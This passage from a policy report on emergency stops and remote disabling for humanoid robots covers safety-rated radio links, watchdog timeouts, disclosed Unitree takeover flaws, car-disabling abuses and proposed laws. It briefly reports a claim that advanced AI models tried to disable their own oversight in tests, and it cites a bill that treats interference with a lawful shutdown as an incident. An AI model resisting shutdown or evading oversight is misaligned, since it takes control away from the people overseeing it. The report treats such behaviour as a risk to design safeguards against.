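The simplest wireless stop is a button that a worker carries. Cattron's *Wireless Emergency Stops* advertises one that clips to a belt and works up to 100 meters away. The testing organization TÜV Nord has certified it to safety integrity level (SIL) 3. IEC 62745 (IEC, 2017), a standard for wireless machine controls, covers portable controls but lets the maker choose the radio protocol and frequency.

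*Athena* (2026), a paper on a tracked rescue robot, reports that a remote stop worked reliably in five settings, including behind a pillar and through a building wall. The team switched it on and off 1,000 times in each setting. Even if none of those 5,000 operations failed, the test would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,700, with 95% confidence. The robot also cuts its own power if it receives no message for 300 milliseconds. This suits a tracked robot, but a robot that has to balance could fall if its power were cut.

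A site-wide stop sends one signal to every robot in an area. Conductix sells a transmitter that it says can stop and restart any number of automated vehicles at once. The company says a site can also have several stop zones, each with its own transmitter and radio channel.

Connecting robots to a building's existing safety system is difficult. Kraus (2026) explains in *Safety Integration in Mobile Machines* that a mobile robot's maker certifies its onboard safety system and normally bars outsiders from accessing it, while the building's equipment may come from several suppliers and use different protocols. Kraus works for HMS Networks, which sells a device that adds an outside stop signal without changing the robot's own safety system. Because wireless delays can be well over 100 milliseconds, the device combines a fast local stop with a slower remote one.

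In *Machine Design*, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics proposes a more elaborate system. Each robot would stay in constant contact with a site-wide controller and request clearance from it to enter a zone. If the zone became crowded, the robot would slow down instead of stopping. The robots would stop less often but depend more on the network.

Remote disabling usually works over the internet, through the maker's servers. It is too slow and unpredictable to save someone from a moving robot, but it can lock a stolen robot or every robot of a model with a dangerous fault. Some makers already have the necessary connection. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that Unitree's G1 had persistent connections to outside servers and sent them sensor data without the user's explicit consent.

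### How a safety-rated radio link works

Engineers do not try to make the radio itself perfectly reliable. They treat it as a "black channel", a connection that may lose, delay, repeat or corrupt any message, and they put the safety checks in the devices at each end. PROFIBUS's *PROFIsafe the solution* describes how this works in PROFIsafe, the protocol that the Siemens team used to stop its G1:

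1. The safety controller sends messages continuously, even when nothing is wrong.
2. The controller and the robot each count the messages. If one goes missing, repeats or arrives out of order, the counts no longer match.
3. Each pair of devices has its own address, so a robot can reject a message meant for another robot.
4. The sender calculates a checksum, a short code derived from the message, the count and the address. The robot repeats the calculation and rejects the message if its result is different.
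5. Every valid new message restarts the robot's watchdog. If the watchdog runs out, the robot stops.
6. After a communication error, a person usually has to confirm that it is safe to resume.

The important feature of a safety-rated link is that losing the signal stops the robot. If the handset's battery died, the robot would stop soon afterward, whereas an ordinary remote control would leave the worker pressing a button that did nothing.

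The checks are very reliable. A SIL 3 safety function may have at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, and PROFIsafe limits communication errors to 1% of that rate, or one in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). This figure doesn't cover the robot's response to the message.

When PROFIsafe detects an error, it usually replaces the data with zeros, which normally cut the machine's power. This response also suits ordinary machines better than humanoids. The protocol has a separate signal for machines with another safe state, such as running slowly, and a humanoid could use that signal to start a controlled stop.

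Boston Dynamics uses a similar method for Spot's software stop. The company says that each registered controller has to keep checking in, and that Spot turns off its motors if one fails to. Each check-in includes a challenge and a response, which the company says helps show that the program at the other end is still responding and that the robot is not receiving old messages.

### Choosing the timeout

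The watchdog's timeout determines how long a robot can keep moving after it loses contact. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes control panels with timeouts typically below 30 milliseconds. SEW-Eurodrive's *Entering safety parameters*, a manual for motor drives, gives 150 milliseconds or more as typical. The Siemens team allowed 192 milliseconds.

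The table shows how far a robot walking at one meter per second travels before the watchdog times out, and how much closer it gets to a person walking toward it at 1.6 meters per second. The robot then needs more distance to stop.

| Timeout | Robot travels | Gap closes by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 milliseconds | 3 cm | 8 cm |
| 150 milliseconds | 15 cm | 39 cm |
| 192 milliseconds | 19 cm | 50 cm |
| 300 milliseconds | 30 cm | 78 cm |
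| 1 second | 1 m | 2.6 m |

A short timeout is better if the network is consistently fast enough to avoid false stops. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) measured how long safety messages took over different networks in an office where other Wi-Fi networks were running. Wi-Fi 6 averaged about 5 milliseconds, but the slowest of 10,000 exchanges took between 73 and 90 milliseconds, depending on the security settings. A private 5G network was slower on average, at 27 to 31 milliseconds, but never took longer than 61. A watchdog that allowed 70 milliseconds for the exchange would have caused no false stops on 5G but at least one in every Wi-Fi test.

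If one message in 10,000 arrived late and each late message triggered a stop, a link that carries 20 messages a second would stop the robot about every eight minutes, or 58 times in an eight-hour shift. On a conveyor, these false stops would only annoy staff, though staff might bypass the system as a result. But if a humanoid fell once in every 10,000 stops, false stops alone would make it fall about once every 174 shifts, and a fleet of 100 would have a fall roughly every two shifts.

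Large buildings make the choice harder because a robot has to switch from one radio transmitter to another as it moves. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same Hamburg university, found that a portable stop took about half a second to reconnect with a good signal and almost six seconds in the worst case. A 192-millisecond watchdog would stop the robot at every switch. Ding and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their G1 within range of a single transmitter, which would not be possible on a warehouse-sized route. The Hamburg team suggests adding a second radio, which could connect to the next transmitter before the first radio disconnects.

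### Robots without a network

A robot in a freight elevator or a basement may have no signal. If it has a watchdog, it stops when it loses the signal, as the G1 did in the lost-connection trials. If it stops only on an explicit command, it keeps going and nobody can stop it remotely. The watchdog design is much safer for an emergency stop, provided the robot can stop without falling.

Few customers would accept a household robot that froze whenever the Wi-Fi dropped, so a maker's remote disable should allow for lost connections. The maker could require the robot to go online every 24 hours to renew its permission to operate. A thief who kept the robot offline could then use it for no more than a day. But if the maker's servers failed for longer than that, every robot it had sold would stop.

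Switching off a robot's AI in a distant data center may not stop the robot either. Motor control and safety supervision already run on the robot, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026), a summary of an article in *The Robot Report*. The summarized article's forecast is that the FCC's Covered List action will probably move more of the remaining AI, such as the software that interprets instructions and chooses tasks, onto robots, though it gives no figures on how many companies are doing this. A robot with all its AI on board could keep working until its battery ran out. A remote stop therefore has to reach the robot's own controller.

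### Stopping a whole fleet at once

A fleet-wide stop reaches robots in very different situations. Even if only one stop in 100 ended in a fall, stopping 1,000 walking robots at once would cause about ten falls, perhaps when no one had been in danger before the stop.

Stairs are the worst place for a two-legged robot to receive a stop command. It may have no room to kneel, and it could fall onto someone below. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, warns that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot mistime a step on stairs and fall. Delays should matter less for a robot that times its own steps, but it still needs somewhere stable to stop. Unless someone is in the way, continuing to the next landing would usually be safer.

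In a hospital, a stopped robot can be dangerous even if it stays upright. It might block a corridor when staff need to move a patient to surgery, and a humanoid of average weight is too heavy for one nurse to carry. A robot stopped while helping a patient out of bed could drop the patient by letting go or trap them by holding on.

A better fleet command would give each robot a short list of acceptable ways to stop, such as finishing the current step, moving to the nearest wall and sitting down. Separate zones would let a hospital stop the robots on one ward without affecting the others. Staff should check each robot before a single command restarts the whole fleet, because someone may be kneeling beside one to find out why it stopped.

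### How a stop command can be misused

Anyone who can send a stop command can also send it at the wrong moment. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) reports experiments on a remotely operated surgical robot in which an attacker who knew the system well could easily use its emergency stop to make the robot unusable. For a walking robot, a badly timed stop could also injure someone.

Security researchers have already taken over commercial robots. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids and the four-legged Go2 and B2. The flaw let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped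 replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

Unitree responded much better the following year. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Olivier Laflamme had found another way to take full control of a G1 from within Bluetooth range and had shown that one robot could attack another. He tested this on only two robots, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread in a warehouse. Unitree fixed the flaw in its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 for this and a second finding. The flaws in the robot's own software are harder to fix, and *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that nobody had verified which versions were safe.

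These cases do not show that Unitree's robots are less secure than other companies' robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are affordable and easy to buy. There is also relatively little cybersecurity research to compare. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and that cybersecurity received less attention.

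An attacker with complete control of a robot can do more than stop it. Laflamme warned that someone could disable the G1's collision detection. An attacker might also be able to block a genuine stop command if it passed through the computer the attacker controlled.

### Defenses

The first defense is authentication, which means checking who sent a command. PROFIsafe's checksum protects against accidental errors, but it cannot verify the sender because anyone who knows the formula can calculate it. An authentication code also depends on a secret key, so an attacker without the key cannot forge a valid message. Each robot should have a different key, so that someone who extracts the key from one robot cannot command the others.

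Authentication takes little time. In 2026 measurements, Beuster and colleagues in the Hamburg group found that authentication calculations caused negligible delay, although the longer messages cut the number of safety devices that could share one radio track from four to two. Sabouri estimates that encryption, authentication and protection against jamming together add about 7 to 25 milliseconds, using methods already proven in the field. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, would require stronger protection for more exposed machines. Where moderately capable attackers might deliberately interfere, it calls for authenticated access and a record of relevant changes.

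A stop-only channel limits the damage if authentication fails. The stop signal goes to a separate receiver that can halt the robot but not steer it or change its software, so an intruder on that channel could interrupt the robot's work but couldn't make it walk into someone. The receiver also has to be independent of the robot's main computer, or an attacker who controlled that computer could make the robot ignore the signal.

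Neither measure prevents jamming. An attacker who floods the radio band with noise can block the genuine messages, and the watchdog then stops the robot. A longer timeout would let the robot keep running through brief interference, but it would also delay the stop. Any robot that must stop when it stops receiving messages has this weakness, which is another reason to make the stop itself safe.

People near the robot also need a local override. They should be able to stop it without a network, whatever commands it is receiving, and to free someone from its grip even after a remote disable has locked the robot. A local override would still work if Unitree owners followed Mayoral-Vilches's advice to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, which could block the maker's remote disable.

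Finally, the system should log every stop command, including who sent it and what the robot did next. The log can expose misuse, though it cannot prevent it. Investigators should rely on a copy stored off the robot, because an intruder could erase one stored on it.

### What happened when lenders could disable cars

American car dealers and lenders have used remote disabling for years. They fit cars with starter interrupters, which can sound a warning or prevent the car from starting if the borrower misses a payment.

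In 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns were sounding. Some owners missed work and had to pay for tow trucks. Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee of the dealership that had sold the cars and said he had used a colleague's password, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010). The dealership had closed his own account when he left, but the colleague's account gave access to all 1,100 customers whose cars had the remote-disabling device, according to *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier on Security, 2010). Server logs led investigators to him, according to *Misused a former coworker's credentials* (Softpedia).

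In a larger case that involved no intruder, the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, sued the loan company USASF Servicing in 2023 and alleged that it had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times. The company admitted that at least 5,200 of its shutdowns affected customers who were not in default or had promised to pay, and blamed programming, system and human errors, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sues auto loan servicer for UDAAP violations* (2023). The regulator counted nearly 80,000 wrongful activations when it included warning sounds (CFPB, *USASF Servicing LLC*).

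The company's alleged errors affected far more drivers than the Austin intrusion. The people and software sending the commands were authorized, so better passwords would not have prevented the errors. A robot maker would need a way to catch its own mistakes, such as requiring a second employee to approve any command that affects more than a few robots.

Starter interrupters have one good safety feature. They keep a parked car from starting but do not cut the engine on a highway. When there is no immediate danger, a remote disable for humanoids could similarly let the robot finish its task and sit down on its charger, then keep it from starting again.

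### Who should hold the control

The car cases involved a company that could disable a product its customers depended on. The user, the employer, the maker or the government might hold that control over a robot, and each would suit a different kind of emergency.

| Who holds it | Best use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| User or bystander | Stopping a nearby robot at once | Nobody may be close enough, or the user may be the one misusing the robot |
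| Employer | Stopping all robots on a site | Managers may discourage stops that delay work |
| Maker | Locking every robot that shares a fault | One error, intrusion or payment dispute could affect every customer |
| Government | Acting when a company refuses to | Officials may act too slowly, or for political reasons |

A worker who sees a robot about to hit someone should be able to stop it without anyone's permission. Some people will press the button unnecessarily, but this does little harm if only one robot stops and it can stop without falling. The employer is best placed to control a site-wide stop because its staff know which corridors must stay clear.

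Makers have the strongest case for a fleet-wide control, since they are likely to be the first to learn of a software fault and can reach robots in thousands of buildings. They also have the most opportunity to abuse it, for example by disabling a robot because its owner missed a payment or had it repaired elsewhere. Owners therefore need a contract or a law that limits the reasons a maker can disable a robot. If the maker went out of business, there might be nobody left to send the command or to unlock a robot it had already disabled.

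A government could hold the stop control itself or order a company to use its own. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with the second kind of power. Direct government control would be faster if the company refused to cooperate. But it would have to reach robots from many makers, so a single stolen key could stop far more machines than an attack on any one company. An order to the maker avoids that danger and leaves a record that a court can review.

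## What a legal stop requirement would have to specify

A law has to define what counts as stopping the robot, no matter who holds the control. Four existing or proposed texts offer a starting point. They cover machinery in general, rubber mills, large AI models and the emotional behavior of humanoids, but none deals directly with a robot that falls over when it stops.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

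The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from January 20, 2027, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). It has no force in the United States, but an American company that sells humanoids in Europe will have to comply with it and may well build one model for both markets.

The Regulation's safety annex, published on EUR-Lex, requires machinery to have at least one emergency stop device that people can see, recognize and reach quickly. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger "safeguard movements". For a two-legged robot, those could include a step to regain balance or a controlled kneel, so the text could allow a stop that does not begin by cutting power.

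A machine is exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures that the risk requires. The maker of a humanoid that falls when stopped might try to claim this exemption. The argument would be weak for the robot as a whole, because a stop could still halt an arm that was crushing someone.

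The chapter on mobile machinery makes a larger exception, under which the section on stopping "does not apply to the travelling function". A humanoid's arms would therefore need an emergency stop under the general rule, while separate requirements cover its walking. The robot must be able to slow down, stop and stay still safely at every speed, load and slope that its maker allows. If someone steers the machine, even by remote control, it may also need an independent emergency stopping device in case the main one fails or loses power. On a vehicle, that could be a second brake, but legs have no obvious equivalent.

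The clause on loss of power or network connection may be the hardest for a balancing robot to meet. Such a loss must not create a hazardous situation, and no moving part or object the machine is holding may fall. If a loose battery connector made a humanoid topple onto someone, its maker would struggle to show that the design complied.

The Regulation sets no maximum stopping time or distance. It relies on technical standards for such details, which are not ready. An annex to the European edition of ISO 10218-1 marks the mobility requirements of the older EU machinery law as "Not covered". According to a guide that Le Fil Robotique reported on in September, none of the five ISO texts it covered on humanoids and legged robots had been published. Until they are, each maker has to justify its own definition of a safe stop.

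### OSHA's rule for rubber mills

A rubber mill squeezes material between two heavy rolls that turn toward each other and can drag in an operator's hand. OSHA's rule for these machines, 29 CFR 1910.216, sets a measurable stopping distance.

eCFR's *Mills and calenders in the rubber and plastics industries* requires a trip control at the front and back of each mill. It can be a bar that the operator's body presses, or a rod or cable close to the rolls that works whether someone pushes or pulls it. An operator whose arm is going into the mill may therefore trigger the stop without having to think about it. Afterward, someone has to reset the switch by hand.

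After someone trips the control, the surface of the rolls may travel no more than 1½ percent of the distance it covers in a minute at full speed. An inspector measures this with the mill running empty at full speed. In a letter to a machinery company, OSHA (1975) calculated that a mill running at 100 feet per minute must stop within 18 inches, which the surface covers in 0.9 seconds at that speed. A roll that slowed steadily from the moment of the trip would take 1.8 seconds to stop in that distance.

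Checking compliance takes only a tape measure and a chalk mark, which is a great advantage. But the rule is poorly drafted because it expresses a distance in inches as a percentage of a speed in feet per minute. A reader could easily conclude that the limit at 100 feet per minute is 1.5 inches, one-twelfth of OSHA's figure. Any numerical rule for robots should include a worked example.

The mill rule also doesn't need to define a safe state, because a stopped roll stays where it is. The rule exempts mills from the trip controls if their fixed position or structure keeps people from reaching the rolls. A robot rule could similarly relax its requirements for a humanoid behind a fence.

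### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the federal government order the shutdown of an AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

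The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices, or a larger system that incorporates one.
- It offers that AI to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that AI in the previous year.

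Covered companies would have to be able to stop the AI from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and would update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a loss of control outside testing, and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in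 the meantime. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

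The bill could in principle apply to robots, because its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously using AI. But the three conditions would probably exclude most robot makers. A company that sells humanoids with all their software on board isn't clearly offering a hosted service. At a hypothetical price of $25,000 per robot, the company would also have to sell 20,000 a year to earn $500 million.

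The developer of a large model that robots use over the internet is a more likely target. But an order under the Act might shut down the model without stopping the robots.

The bill would require the Department to consider a graduated response, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or switching to a backup. This approach would suit robots well. For a humanoid, it might mean slowing its walk, preventing it from lifting anything or restoring an earlier version of its software.

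### China's switch for emotions

On December 2, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites public comment from December 3 to 9 on whether to start work on them, so makers do not have to comply with them yet.

One of the nine is an ethics standard that would require a one-click control to turn off a robot's emotional mode, according to *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026). The control could end a robot's simulated affection without stopping its physical movement. The standard would also prohibit robots from encouraging emotional dependence and require a user's consent before intimate contact.

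A requirement to stop the robot's movement would fit better in the mechanical-safety standard, another of the nine. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that China's science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines on November 30 that call for "safety and controllability with human oversight". That principle is reasonable, but a laboratory could not test a robot against it.

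### Which robots to cover and who can stop them

An American rule would first have to define the machines it covers. It could then combine a measurable limit, like the mill rule's, with provisions for what happens after the stop, like the EU's.

A definition based on appearance would run into the problem that the IEEE study group could not solve. A physical test is more practical. The rule could cover any mobile robot that cannot stay upright without power and whose fall would release more than, say, 50 joules. That would include Unitree's G1, whose fall releases about 215 joules, but not a two-kilogram toy whose center of mass drops 20 centimeters, which releases about 4 joules. A humanoid on a wide wheeled base could follow the ordinary emergency-stop rules instead. The rule should also cover robots that a person steers remotely.

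Anyone near the robot should be able to stop it without an app, a password or training. Someone pinned against its chest couldn't reach a button on its back, so the rule could require a control within reach from every side. Another option, similar to the mill's body bar, is a pressure-sensitive surface on the chest and forearms that triggers a stop on contact. A robot that carries boxes against its chest would then need to reliably tell a box from a person.

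The EU text usefully limits remote control of an autonomous mobile machine to stopping it, starting it or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor may take these actions only while they can see the machine and its surroundings, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting the machine, but it could prevent a supervisor from stopping it just after a camera failed, when a stop might be most necessary. An American rule should require a clear view only for restarting or moving the robot.

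### The safe state and the time and distance to reach it

The safe state must be one an inspector can check. A rule might require that the robot is still, is not trapping anyone and would stay in place if its power failed. A standing two-legged robot can meet the first two conditions but not the third. The rule therefore needs one deadline for the robot to stand still and a later one for it to sit or kneel with the power off. The second deadline should allow a delay if someone is on the floor where the robot would kneel.

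The rule also needs to cover what the robot's hands do during a stop, since letting go could free a trapped wrist but drop a patient the robot is holding. It could require the robot to stop squeezing at once and to have a separate release control for rescuers.

The time limit should start when someone presses the button, as it does in the mill rule's measurement, so that it includes any delay in the electronics. Ding and colleagues' slowest figures for the G1 were about 0.27 seconds to react and one second to come to rest. If a robot with those figures slowed steadily during that second, it would travel 77 centimeters before stopping if it started at one meter per second, or 39 centimeters at half that speed.

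A distance limit therefore also works as a speed limit. If the rule allowed 50 centimeters, this robot could walk no faster than about 0.65 meters per second near people unless its maker shortened its stopping distance. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on April 1, 2027, recommend a maximum of 0.5 meters per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

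The mill formula would be less suitable because its limit rises with speed, while a person standing one meter away needs a fixed limit. The formula would allow a robot 90 centimeters to stop at one meter per second and 1.8 meters at two meters per second.

### Reliability and testing

If lawmakers required performance level d for the whole stop, as for an industrial robot's most critical functions, they would in effect keep two-legged robots away from people, because balance software has no such grade yet. That may be the right policy for now, but if so, lawmakers should adopt it openly rather than through a technical requirement.

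A more flexible rule would set separate requirements for the two stages of a stop. The button, the safety controller and the signal to the legs would have to reach level d, which is possible with existing components. The movement that follows would have to achieve a minimum success rate in tests.

If a robot completed 3,000 stops without a fall, a laboratory could be 95% confident that it falls in fewer than about one stop in 1,000. At two minutes per trial, the test would take 100 hours, which is practical. But the result would not be very reassuring, because a robot that fell once in 1,000 stops would fall about every 100 days if people stopped it ten times a day. The employer would still need to keep people out of its reach.

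The test conditions matter as much as the number of trials. A maker would get the best results by stopping an unloaded robot on a dry floor with both feet down. The rule should also require stops with one foot in the air, with a full load, on a slope and with a low battery. If the laboratory divided 3,000 trials equally among ten conditions, each condition would get only 300, and 300 trials without a fall show only that the fall rate under that condition is below about one in 100.

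A software update that changes a robot's walking controller could invalidate earlier test results. The rule would have to state which updates require new tests, so that a maker couldn't certify a robot with one version of the software and sell it with an untested version.

### Lost connections, restarts and records

Under the EU Regulation, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a specified time. An American rule would need to specify that time, or a method for calculating it from the robot's speed and surroundings. It should apply only to connections that safety depends on. The rule should also require a robot to sit down before its battery runs too low for a controlled descent.

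Besides the usual manual reset and separate start command, the rule should require whoever restarts a fallen or kneeling humanoid to check the floor around it first, because the robot could hit someone as it stands up.

Under the EU Regulation, a machine that changes its own behavior by learning must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems. Makers must ensure this data stays available for a year. A log of safety software versions and interventions must cover five years. Because both records exist only to let national authorities check compliance, an injured worker might not have an automatic right to see them.

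An American rule could require less data and make it more useful. The robot would only need to record when the stop command arrived, when it stopped moving, its final posture and its software version, none of which requires camera footage. Makers should also have to report failed stops from every workplace, so that a regulator could compare the real rate of falls with the laboratory result.

### Robots already in use

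Under the mill rule, only new installations have to place the rolls at least 50 inches above the operator's floor, but every mill has to meet the stopping limit. A robot rule could make a similar distinction, requiring buttons and pressure sensors only on new models and giving makers a year or two to update older robots with software that lets them stop more gently.

Some older robots could not meet the limit even with new software, and some makers will have gone out of business. Employers could keep using those robots behind a fence. A maker might also need the FCC's permission to add a stop button to an older foreign-made model.

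### Two wordings applied to the same robot

Suppose a legislature is choosing between requiring a robot to "cut power immediately" and requiring it to come to a stop within 1.5 seconds and 80 centimeters, then reach a posture it can hold without power.

A humanoid the size of Boston Dynamics' Atlas is walking at one meter per second toward a worker crouching 1.5 meters ahead when a colleague presses the stop button.

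Under the first wording, the robot complies with the law because its motors lose power within about a tenth of a second, but it then falls. If it topples forward without folding, its head lands about 1.9 meters from its feet, so its upper body comes down on the worker.

Under the second wording, a robot that stopped as the G1 did in its slowest case would travel 77 centimeters and stand about 73 centimeters from the worker. Nobody would be hurt if the controller worked, but the robot would still depend on software and a battery to stay upright until it sat down, so the worker should move away.

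The second wording is much better in this case, though it has gaps of its own.

| Situation | "Cut power immediately" | Stable safe state within set limits |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is in the robot's path | The robot may fall on them | The robot stops short if its software works |
| A hand is crushing someone's arm | The grip may loosen at once | The arms need their own, faster limit |
| The balance software has failed | The robot falls but stops walking | The robot may keep moving |
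| The robot is on a staircase | It probably falls | It may need longer to reach a landing |
| An inspector checks compliance | One electrical measurement | Many trials under different conditions |

A complete rule would require a separate safety controller, as a backup, to cut the power if the robot was still moving after the deadline for stopping. The robot might fall, but a heavy machine that keeps walking after a stop command is probably more dangerous. The rule would also need an exception for stairs, or a ban on robots using stairs while people are below.

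### Why the stop should not depend on the AI model

Many humanoids use one AI model to interpret instructions and choose tasks, and a separate controller to move the joints and keep the robot balanced. The stop should not depend on the model that chooses tasks, because that model may be the reason someone needs to stop the robot. If it has mistaken a crouching worker for a box, it may not detect a need to stop. The computer running the model could also freeze, or an intruder could take control of it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes a supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act who says that advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight in controlled tests.

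A stop that works independently of the task model is also easier to certify. Makers may update the model every few weeks, and if the stop relied on it, each update could invalidate the safety tests.

The balance controller is a different matter, since a two-legged robot needs some working software to stop upright. An independent stop could work as follows:

1. The button or sensor sends its signal to a safety controller that is separate from the task model's computer.
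2. The safety controller blocks all further movement commands from the task model.
3. A fallback controller brings the robot to a standstill and then lowers it. Its software stays fixed between certified updates.
4. The safety controller cuts the power once the robot is down, or when the deadline passes.

The EU Regulation supports parts of this design. The control system of an autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. Makers must also prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation.

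A laboratory could test the separation by pressing the stop while the task model's computer was sending commands to keep walking, then repeating the test with that computer unplugged. If the robot stopped differently in the two tests, the laboratory would have to find out why before certifying the robot.

### Legal routes to a requirement

No single federal agency currently has the power to impose a stop requirement on every robot. The main ways to impose one differ in which robots they cover and how much evidence they require. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the OSHA figure.

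| Route | Robots it could reach | Likely time | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standard | New and existing robots at work | Seven years or more | Proof of a significant risk and a feasible remedy |
| CPSC standard | New household robots | Several years | Injury and cost evidence, and proof that voluntary standards fall short |
| Act of Congress | Potentially all robots | Unpredictable, plus one to three years for detailed rules | A majority in both chambers and the president's signature |
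| State law | Robots sold or used in that state | One or two years | A majority in the legislature and no conflict with federal law |
| Federal purchasing | Robots that agencies and contractors use | Months for one contract, a year or more for a general rule | A reasonable government need |

OSHA is the natural choice for warehouses, but it is slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. OSHA adopted many of its early machine rules quickly because Congress had given it a two-year power to turn existing consensus standards into law. That power expired in 1973. OSHA now has to show that workers face a significant risk and that employers can feasibly reduce it. With few humanoids at work, OSHA would have little injury data.

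Consumer rules can take even longer. The table-saw proposal that the CPSC withdrew in 2025 began with a petition in 2003. The dresser tip-over law that Congress passed in December 2022 led to a mandatory standard much faster, because the CPSC could adopt an existing voluntary one, which it voted to do the following spring. A similar law for household robots would work only if a good test for stopping them already existed.

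Congress could require a stop function without the agencies' usual findings, but the engineering work would still have to be done. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its first rules. A robot law with the same deadline would probably produce a power-cut requirement, because no other kind of stop has a standard method yet. Congress could instead give an agency two or three years to develop a test, and require barriers around two-legged robots in the meantime.

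Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to favor voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks, Le Fil Robotique reports. The lack of a test is a good reason to involve companies such as Agility in writing one, but it doesn't justify leaving compliance optional once the test exists.

Federal purchasing is the easiest place to start. An agency that wanted 50 humanoids for a supply depot could make the stop test a condition of the contract and publish the results. This would protect only the people around those robots, but it would give OSHA and the CPSC some of the evidence they lack.

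### State laws and federal preemption

States can act faster than federal agencies, but federal law may override, or "preempt", their rules. The risk of preemption depends on whether a state regulates the workplace, the product or the AI.

A state generally needs an OSHA-approved plan to regulate a workplace issue that a federal standard already covers. OSHA has no robot standard, so Georgia, which has no plan, could argue that it is free to write its own standard. An employer might reply that OSHA's general machine rules already cover the issue. Oregon is in a stronger position because it has a plan.

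A State Plan standard that differs from the federal one and applies to products sold across state lines must be justified by compelling local conditions and must not unduly burden commerce. Such conditions could be hard to show for humanoids, which fall the same way in every state. *Stopping Limits*, in the California Code of Regulations, avoids this problem for rubber mills by using the federal limit of 1½ percent.

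States have more freedom to regulate household robots until a CPSC safety standard takes effect. After that, a state generally cannot keep a different standard for the same risk unless the agency grants an exemption. A weak federal standard could therefore override a stronger state law, but it would not normally prevent an injured person from suing the maker.

The outlook for AI laws is less settled. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill on advanced AI, would prohibit states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But on November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published a summary under which states would keep laws that give more protection than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no matching bill text had followed. Lieu also wants federal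 AI rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

A state that wants a stop requirement to survive either version should regulate the robot's physical behavior, for example by limiting how far a humanoid may travel after someone presses the button. Such a limit has little to do with a developer's transparency or audits. A requirement that the AI developer report each failed stop would be much easier to challenge, so the state should place the reporting duty on the robot's maker, in a separate clause that a court could strike out without removing the stopping limit.

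## Would a required stop prevent injuries?

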